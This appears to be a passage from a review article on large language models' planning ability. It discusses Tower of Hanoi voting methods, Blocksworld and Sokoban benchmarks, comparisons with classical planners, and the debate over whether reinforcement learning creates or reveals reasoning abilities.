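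Each request to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and the model returns the move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats each request until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that such answers were more often wrong.

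Voting works because independent mistakes seldom agree. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 0.1 percent. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes. The lead needed to win a vote grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

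MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake. One move needed 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. Repeated mistakes like this are the main danger for the method, since voting helps only when the right answer is more common than the wrong ones.

The researchers also measured how often GPT-4.1 mini and other models made errors on single moves from puzzles of different sizes. The error rate did not noticeably rise with the number of disks. Since positions with more disks are apparently not much harder to handle one at a time, the higher error rates in Apple's larger puzzles probably came from difficulty working out the method or keeping track of everything in a single long reply.

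The result shows that a language model can carry out a very long plan. It doesn't show that the model can find one, because the prompt contained this rule:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Anyone who follows the rule solves the puzzle without looking ahead, and a few lines of code could do the same. People had already done the planning, as with the Blocksworld prompts that spelled out how to stack the blocks, and had divided the task into single moves. The planning is therefore part of the scaffold, meaning the prompts and software around the model.

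Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insight," which produces a strategy, from "execution," and acknowledge that they tested only execution. They add that models given no strategy most often suggest the same rule the researchers supplied. A model could therefore have produced the rule itself, but recalling a published rule for a famous puzzle is easier than finding a plan for an unfamiliar one.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem, voted on them and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved 100 percent of the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. The model did some of the planning, but people designed the procedure for splitting and voting.

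MAKER's success also limits what we can conclude from Apple's test with a supplied algorithm. Apple's algorithm is recursive, so a model has to keep track of which smaller stack it is moving and why, all in one long reply. MAKER's rule needs only the position and the last move. Apple's finding may therefore apply only to that way of following instructions, since a much weaker model did well with a simpler rule and a fresh prompt for each move.

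### Counting in a corridor

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced it to a single box in a straight corridor, with the player at one end and the goal at the other. The only solution is to move in the same direction the right number of times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, in four orientations, with eight attempts at each.

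Accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and it was close to zero in the longest corridors. Monti and colleagues suggest that this is a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but a straight corridor requires no planning. Their own analysis points to counting errors as a simpler cause. The corridor appears in the prompt as a row of identical characters, which the model has to count exactly because one extra move makes the answer wrong.

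If a model has a small chance *q* of losing count at each square, it gets a corridor of length *ℓ* right with probability (1 − *q*)*ˡ*. This is the same formula as before, applied to reading the puzzle instead of solving it. The formula fits the general decline but not GPT-5-mini's unusually good results at around 50 squares, which the researchers suspect come from memorization.

The models wrote more for longer corridors and often reached the 32,768-token limit while repeating the same thought. Unlike the models in Apple's study, they did not cut their reasoning short, so that drop in effort is not a general feature of failing reasoning models.

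Monti and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and let a conventional planner find the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, although the planner should have nearly eliminated the failures if choosing or listing the moves had been the main difficulty. Invalid PDDL caused only seven errors in 320 attempts. Most of the other failures came from valid PDDL that described the wrong corridor, so the planner solved a different puzzle. Vertical corridors, which the prompt spreads over many lines, caused the most trouble.

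The researchers conclude that longer reasoning alone will not overcome these limits. Their experiment is too narrow to establish that, because it tested only three models under a fixed token limit and ran the two from OpenAI only at medium reasoning effort. They suggest numbering the rows and columns in future tests, which would remove most of the counting and show whether the models have any other difficulty with a corridor.

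## How well do reasoning models plan?

Given one attempt, a plain prompt and no tools, the best reasoning models now do about as well as specialized planning software on a broad set of problems where any valid plan counts. They are less good at finding the shortest plan, still trail the software in some domains, and cost far more to run. Models have also done badly on tests of whether they can tell what is impossible, though most of those tests used older or smaller models.

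### o1-preview in September 2024

Results on planning tests began to change with OpenAI's o1-preview. Within about a week of its release, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it and a smaller model, o1-mini, on the PlanBench problems that standard models had been failing for two years. The prompts for these tests contained no solved example.

| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 587 of 600 (97.8%) | 340 of 600 (56.7%) |
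| Disguised with misleading words | 317 of 600 (52.8%) | 115 of 600 (19.2%) |
| Disguised with random strings | 224 of 600 (37.3%) | – |
| Plain Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | 26 of 110 (23.6%) | – |

No standard model had reached 5 percent on the disguised problems with the group's ordinary prompts, so even 37 percent was a large jump. The difference between the two disguises is hard to interpret because the group wrote the random-string problems in PDDL and the misleading-word problems in English. Adding a solved example cut the score on the misleading-word problems from 317 to 247.

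The larger problems all needed at least 20 actions, and most of o1-preview's successes needed fewer than 28. But the number of reasoning tokens levelled off as the plans got longer. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how long this early version could reason, which would explain part of the decline.

The group also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible requirement to the goal. o1-preview called 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for the remaining 54. With random strings, it recognized only 16 percent of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called a problem impossible, whether it was or not.

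Results stayed mixed for a while. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and found that even the best model did not plan robustly. The models had particular trouble when a plan had to coordinate many resources.

### Models against competition winners

The 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp, reports a much harder test. It uses 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, generated so that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the main PlanBench set, and some plans had more than 1,000 actions.

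Each model had one attempt at each problem, written in PDDL, and VAL checked the plans. The researchers compared the models with three planners: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per problem. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain the best planner and two of the models solved.

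| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
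| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 problems | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

DecStar solved 227 problems and LAMA 204, so GPT-5 matched the baseline and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both competition winners. Gemini's lead of 11 problems over DecStar is small, and another run might reverse it. Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones. Random names should not make a problem easier, so differences of that size within a domain are probably luck. The planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three in each domain would have solved 253 problems.

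The models' scores varied widely between domains. They did best where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Rovers was their weakest domain relative to the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 problems, while LAMA solved 34. These problems involve up to 29 vehicles that must collect samples, take pictures and send back data, which fits the earlier finding about coordinating resources. In Miconic, all three planners solved every problem, but Gemini missed nine. Running an elevator is a simple task, but the largest problem had 470 passengers and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions, so length may have been the difficulty, though GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions.

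A smaller comparison favored the language model more strongly. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all of a set of 48 hard Blocksworld problems, while Fast Downward solved 13 and another planner, OPTIC, solved 22. But the researchers chose problems that would strain the planners, and they stopped the planners after five minutes. So although the result is good evidence about GPT-5.2, it only weakly indicates which approach is better in general.

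### Do the names still matter?

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer problems with random names than with familiar ones, GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer. GPT-4 had earlier solved 87 percent fewer on Mystery Blocksworld. Familiar names therefore still help, but the best models can mostly plan without them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, which shows that meaningful names contributed something to its original score, but it still solved 231 without them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the losses on disguised problems confirm that recent progress comes from knowledge of the world and not from symbolic search. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

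A better objection is that a model might recognize a domain even when its words are replaced with random strings. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often did. In Sokoban, for example, it noticed that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognized Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the domains it recognized, it could have drawn on what it had learned about them in training.

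Gemini did not do much worse in the domains it didn't recognize, which it should have done if recognition explained its high score. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the four domains it didn't recognize and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. Recognizing Blocksworld might suggest a method, but it would not supply the answer to a new problem with hundreds of blocks.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's public interface provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. This weakens the evidence about recognition, because Gemini could have recognized a domain without this appearing in the summary.

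The same Google DeepMind study also tested another disguise, in which Blocksworld becomes a puzzle about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table becomes a "root node", the hand becomes a "transfer node", and unstacking a block becomes detaching a point that has nothing attached to it. This is close to the readable disguise that critics of Mystery Blocksworld had wanted, with rules in ordinary technical English and short names such as "n12" for the points. The vocabulary is familiar to models because computer scientists often write about graphs, but knowing how physical blocks behave no longer helps. On three sets of problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 of 124 in the usual form and 41 as graphs.

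Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens when the problems were disguised with random names. It sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, which may account for some of the remaining losses.

### How much came from the prompt?

Very little of the improvement came from prompt engineering. Corrêa and colleagues used the same prompt, taken from an earlier study, for every model and changed only the domain and the problem. The prompt includes a solved problem from each of two other domains, Gripper and Logistics, and a short checklist with items such as the requirement that each action be legal when it is taken. Unlike the best Blocksworld prompts for GPT-4, it gives no hint about how to choose an action.

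With the prompt held constant, the scores show how quickly the models changed.

| Model | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the test date from April and August 2025, so the biggest improvement took less than four months. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the prompt asked for only the plan and so left GPT-4.1, a standard model, no room to reason.

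### Shortest plans

The newest results come from sliding puzzles, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty space. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Some boards had up to three blocked cells. A brief prompt asked for the shortest complete solution, and the models had three attempts at each board, without tools.

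| Model | Valid plans (of 960) | Legal moves, goal not reached | Illegal move | Shortest possible plan | Average extra moves in valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 960 | 0 | 0 | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 960 | 0 | 0 | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 802 | 142 | 16 | 0% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 808 | 135 | 17 | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 576 | 338 | 46 | 0% | 19.1 |
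| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 538 | 389 | 33 | 0.8% | 19.8 |

Astra, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, and two Claude models solved every board on every attempt. They also solved every board in a second set that needed 50 or 60 moves. But their plans were inefficient. On the second set, even Astra's plans averaged more than twice the shortest possible length.

Cheng and Ling chose only boards with a solution in which every move brings a tile one cell closer to its destination, so the shortest plan never has to move a tile out of the way and bring it back later. This made the shortest plan easier to find than on an arbitrary board, but the best model still missed it nearly three-quarters of the time.

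Most of the weaker models' failed plans consisted entirely of legal moves that did not reach the goal, which Cheng and Ling classify as a failure of coordination rather than execution. The two are hard to separate in a sliding puzzle, though. A move is just a direction, and most directions are legal from most positions, so a model that has the tile positions wrong will usually still make legal moves. Some of these failures could come from the same accumulated errors that ruin long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi.

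Gemini 3 Pro had found shortest plans much more often in the April 2026 study by Bohnet and colleagues, which used Blocksworld. In most of its problems, the blocks needed for the goal stood in separate towers, and this makes the length of the best plan easy to calculate. Every block on top of a needed block costs two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Every needed block except the lowest in the goal then costs two more. If *T* is the set of needed blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

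2 × Σ depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum covers every block *b* in *T*. The easiest problem in one set asks for block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions, and Gemini found one of that length.

| Set of problems | What makes them harder | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Valid plans, LAMA |
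|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | more and taller towers, more needed blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Harvest | more towers, one needed block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| High Towers | taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | two needed blocks in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini solved 61 of the 174 problems, and 43 of those plans were as short as possible. The longest plan had 788 actions. Bohnet and colleagues' detailed results don't quite support their claim that the model either finds the best plan or fails. In one Harvest problem, it used 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

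For most of these problems, clearing the needed blocks and then building the goal from the bottom gives the shortest plan. This method is not optimal when two needed blocks share a tower, because the best plan moves one of them straight onto the new tower while clearing the other. Gemini usually missed this shortcut, and its valid plans were typically a quarter to a third longer than necessary. The sliding puzzles had no such simple method. Models seem to find shortest plans reliably when a simple method produces them, and much less reliably when they have to compare alternatives.

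LAMA's poor result in this study is weak evidence of its ability, because the researchers stopped it after 60 seconds. An optimal planner with the same limit solved almost no problems. LAMA had solved 28 of the 45 large Blocksworld problems in the Corrêa study, which allowed 30 minutes per problem. According to that study, conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan must be the shortest.

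### Recognizing what is impossible

One valid plan is enough to prove that a problem has a solution, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions, usually by finding a general reason the goal is out of reach. Reasoning helps a good deal with this. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) includes 28 mazes that have no route to the exit. GPT-5.4 claimed to have found a route in 25 of them without reasoning and in 6 with a medium amount of reasoning. The latter result is much better than o1-preview's on unsolvable Blocksworld problems, though the tasks are different and an error rate of one in five is still high.

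*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability along with other parts of planning. It has 1,040 open-ended questions, 130 for each of eight tasks, drawn from 13 domains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a standard model, GPT-4o, and two of OpenAI's reasoning models.

| Task | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is legal now | 25 | 44 | 0 |
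| State what an action will change | 78 | 89 | 79 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 68 |
| Name an action that can never become legal | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Find the first illegal action in a plan | 62 | 26 | 70 |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 54 | 46 | 5 |
| Name a fact that every valid plan must make true on the way | 29 | 56 | 49 |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | 55 | 80 | 78 |

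Kokel and colleagues concluded that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a given state, but strict scoring and counting errors may explain some of the low scores. GPT-OSS 120B chose a useful next action 78 percent of the time, which is hard to do without knowing which actions are legal, yet it scored zero when it had to list them. A list counted as correct only if it contained every legal action and nothing else. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would have risen from 44 to 57 percent. Its low score for finding illegal actions also seems to reflect trouble with counting, since 86 percent of its wrong answers were off by one position.

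The researchers also limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output, and the GPT-OSS models to 4,000. A reasoning model can easily use that many before it reaches an answer. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3, the company's standard model, on six of the eight tasks, possibly because of the limit. These scores are therefore poor evidence of what reasoning models can do with enough tokens.

Every model had difficulty naming an action that can never become legal. o1-preview answered 16 of these questions correctly. In nine of them, the right answer was that no such action exists, and in four, it gave the fairly obvious answer that a block cannot be placed on or removed from itself.

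A later study suggests that this is a separate weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran the same benchmark on open models with up to 27 billion parameters and looked for patterns in which questions each model got right. The best balance between fit and simplicity came from a formula with two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

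Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are how much of each a question requires, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

One ability, which mostly covered checking and applying actions, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other, which covered the questions about what can never happen and what every plan must include, barely improved. Explicitly asking the models to think about these questions helped most of the Qwen models but made all three Gemma 4 models worse.

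Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the models' own judgments. The internal activity apparently contained some relevant information that was not reflected in the models' answers.

All of these models are small compared with GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the larger models may not share the weakness. Even if they do, they could still plan well, because a solver can find a valid plan without knowing everything that is impossible.

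### Cost

Reasoning made planning much more expensive. In September 2024, 100 PlanBench problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on a plain problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second.

The gap in computing resources remains large for newer models. The planners in the Corrêa study used one processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of GPU memory. A model can still be faster on problems that are too hard for a planner. On the hard Blocksworld problems in *SafeGen-LLM*, GPT-5.2 averaged 102 seconds and Fast Downward averaged 218, including the many runs that hit the time limit. Newer models can also need less reasoning than older ones. In *From Pixels to BFS*, GPT-5.5 at its low setting solved seven more mazes than GPT-5.4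 at the same setting and used 36 percent fewer tokens per solved maze.

Conventional planners need a formal description of the problem, which the Corrêa study also gave the models. Kokel and colleagues point out that anyone who already has that description will usually do better to run a planner. A language model can also work from an ordinary English description, so nobody has to write a formal one in PDDL. Its plans are not guaranteed to be correct, but when a formal description is available, the validator VAL can check them with little computation.

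## Did the later successes refute the earlier claim?

The success of reasoning models refuted the strongest reading of "LLMs can't plan", which is that no large language model could ever plan. It did not change what GPT-4 and its contemporaries got wrong, and it is only indirect evidence about what they could have done with better prompts. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same slogan for several different claims.

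### Three claims in one slogan

The earlier claim can mean that certain models failed with certain prompts, that those models couldn't plan with any prompt, or that models of their kind can never plan. Valmeekam and colleagues made statements of all three kinds in their September 2024 study, which reported o1-preview's scores.

| Claim | Wording in the study | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| These models fail with these prompts | "no LLM achieves even 5% on our test set" | Still true of the models and prompts tested |
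| These models lack the ability | Disguised problems betray "their essentially approximate retrieval nature" | Wrong for some models, unsettled for GPT-4 |
| Models of this kind can never have it | "planning cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone" | Wrong if "this kind" means the basic design, open if it means the training |

The best test of whether a model lacked an ability is to try other prompts on the same model. On plain Blocksworld, AoT+ raised GPT-4's score from 35 to 82 percent, though the prompt also demonstrated a method. On disguised problems, GPT-4 never scored above 14 percent, even with 25 attempts at each problem. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, another standard model, reached 38 percent by criticizing its own plans, so it clearly had some of the ability. Whether GPT-4 had any remains unclear.

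The statement about approximate retrieval is harder to test. It rules out planning by language models only if they are all approximate retrievers, so its defenders can say that any model that plans successfully isn't a retriever. Kambhampati's argument that a constant amount of time per token rules out search was easier to refute. DeepSeek-R1 also produces one token at a time, and it solved 93 of the 360 competition problems with random names by writing out long reasoning first.

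The critics were sometimes more cautious than the slogan. The title of the 2024 study includes the word "still" in its claim that LLMs can't plan, which leaves room for change. In the text, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that standard models were "unlikely to achieve" the kind of reasoning that planning needs, a forecast that could be reasonable even if it turned out wrong.

Their opponents also combined the claims. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* says that new models overturn the conclusion that language models cannot reliably solve simple planning tasks. But GPT-5's success can't show that GPT-4 could plan. The paper's own conclusion that the newest models "might finally be able to plan" implies that the older ones couldn't.

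### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a "large reasoning model", "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs", so they did not count it as an exception to their claim. They described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. Under this distinction, "LLMs can't plan" could remain true even though o1-preview had just solved 98 percent of the plain problems.

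One objection is that this moves the boundary after the result is known. If every model that learns to plan leaves the category, no result can count against the claim. The evidence for a difference in kind was also thin at the time. OpenAI had published few details, so the researchers had to guess how o1 worked. They supposed it combined a language model, probably a modified GPT-4o, with reinforcement learning, and perhaps with a search through possible chains of thought before each answer. They compared it to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with chains of thought in place of moves.

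The reply is that reinforcement learning produced a different sort of system. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program rewards the answers that pass a check. One can find out whether a model was trained this way without looking at its planning scores, so "reasoning model" is not just a name for any model that plans well.

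Kambhampati and colleagues had also partly described the exception before o1 appeared, in a footnote about training on step-by-step data. The group then published o1-preview results that were awkward for its own position.

The new category is therefore defensible, but it makes the original claim much weaker. Many readers would have taken "LLMs can't plan" to mean that the technology had to be replaced, or at least paired with an external planner. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by contrast, came from applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained language model, which changed the training but not the design. Corrêa and colleagues also think reasoning training probably explains GPT-5's improvement, but they call GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro language models rather than putting them in a new category.

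### Did training reveal an ability or create one?

If reinforcement learning only brought out an ability that standard models already had, the earlier failures happened mostly because the prompts didn't elicit it, but if it created the ability, the critics were right about the models they tested. Researchers have argued over this mainly with mathematics and programming problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model produces *n* answers to a problem and *c* are right, the estimate for that problem is

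pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn at random are all wrong.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved as it trained on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
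|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning made correct answers far more common, but it slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 with repeated attempts and the trained one solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, improved the success rate at every number of attempts.

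Some of their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. They argued that the original model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning, but they analyzed only two problems. Their models also had at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier developers may train for much longer.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can get the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a correct answer only if another language model judges the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

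Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. Of 25 very hard problems the original model had solved in one set, 24 had at least one sound solution. Neither check is conclusive, since the hand-checked sample was small and a model can misjudge reasoning. The dispute matters less for planning because the answer is the whole plan, VAL checks every action, and a model is very unlikely to guess a valid twenty-step plan.

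A more important question is whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it has never solved. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method struggles. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

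advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems.

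Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this by giving partial credit. They turned Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by their colored tape, into programming problems in a new notation. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1 percent of the problems. It then suddenly improved and eventually solved all 100 test problems.

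This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The test set had 100 problems, so 128 failures on each would make 12,800 attempts without a success. The model's average chance of success would then probably be below about 0.02 percent, which is hard to call a hidden ability. But people supplied the partial rewards that led the model toward a solution, and Sun and colleagues found that trained models still did badly on problems that required a completely different approach.

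In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked about 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. Since the teacher's solutions introduced new reasoning, the gain doesn't show that the models would have discovered that reasoning on their own.

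### Choosing between known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran an experiment closer to Mystery Blocksworld. They replaced the numbers from 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and gave a small Qwen model a key to translate them. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of additions and multiplications. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The first type is easier to solve by working forward and the second by working backward.

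The researchers first trained separate copies of the model to work forward, backward, or in a randomly chosen direction. They then trained each copy on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only copy at about 50 percent. The copy trained on both methods reached at least 95 percent, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge.

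Experiments on combining skills have produced mixed results. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small Llama model scored 37 percent on one test of combined skills when it learned the component skills first and then trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 10 percent when it trained only on examples of the combined task. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and they solved almost no problems that called for a new strategy. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is still unclear how much reinforcement learning teaches completely new skills.

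For planning, the most plausible account is that standard models already had many of the necessary skills. They could often identify what an action would change and follow a method for moving blocks when a prompt demonstrated one. Reinforcement learning could have made these skills reliable and trained the models when to use them. This account fits the experiments with small models, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A good test would be to give DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 hundreds of attempts at the same disguised problems.

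Even that test would mean little for very long plans. A standard model that chose the right action 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 20-step plan in about one attempt in three, but a 200-step plan in about one in 28,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct answer. At some point, it is no longer useful to say that the model already had the ability. A planner that succeeds once in 28,000 attempts needs either more training or a validator to check a very large number of attempts.

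### PDDL-Instruct

Reinforcement learning for general reasoning was not the only kind of training that worked on disguised problems. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, introduced PDDL-Instruct, which trains a model to check each action as it plans. It has two phases:

1. The model studies valid and invalid plans, with explanations of whether each action's preconditions hold and what the action changes.
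2. The model writes its own plans, including the state before and after every action. VAL checks them, and the researchers use its feedback to train the model further, for up to 15 rounds.

At test time, the model had to write a plan without feedback. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in each domain. The full method used VAL's detailed error messages and 15 rounds.

| Model | Training | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
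|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | explanations only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | both phases | 94 | 64 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | none | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | explanations only | 41 | 17 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | both phases | 91 | 59 | 78 |

Llama-3-8B's rise from 1 to 64 percent on disguised problems is striking for a model with 8 billion parameters. o1-preview had scored 53 percent, though on different problems. Llama-3-8B reached 49 percent when VAL reported only whether an action was valid, so the content of the error messages apparently helped in training. The Arizona State group had found little such benefit on disguised problems when it put error messages into GPT-4's prompts.

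If the result holds, the line between standard models and reasoning models is less sharp than Valmeekam and colleagues suggested. A standard model learned to solve most of the disguised problems after about 30 hours of training on two graphics cards. However, the method partly resembles reinforcement learning, because a program checked the model's attempts and the model learned from the results.

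However, Verma and colleagues do not make clear whether the training included disguised problems. They say that they tested the models on unseen domains, but their sample training prompts all use Blocksworld, which is also one of the test domains. Solving the disguised version would be good evidence of a general skill if the models trained only on plain Blocksworld, but if they also trained on the disguised version, they may have learned its vocabulary.

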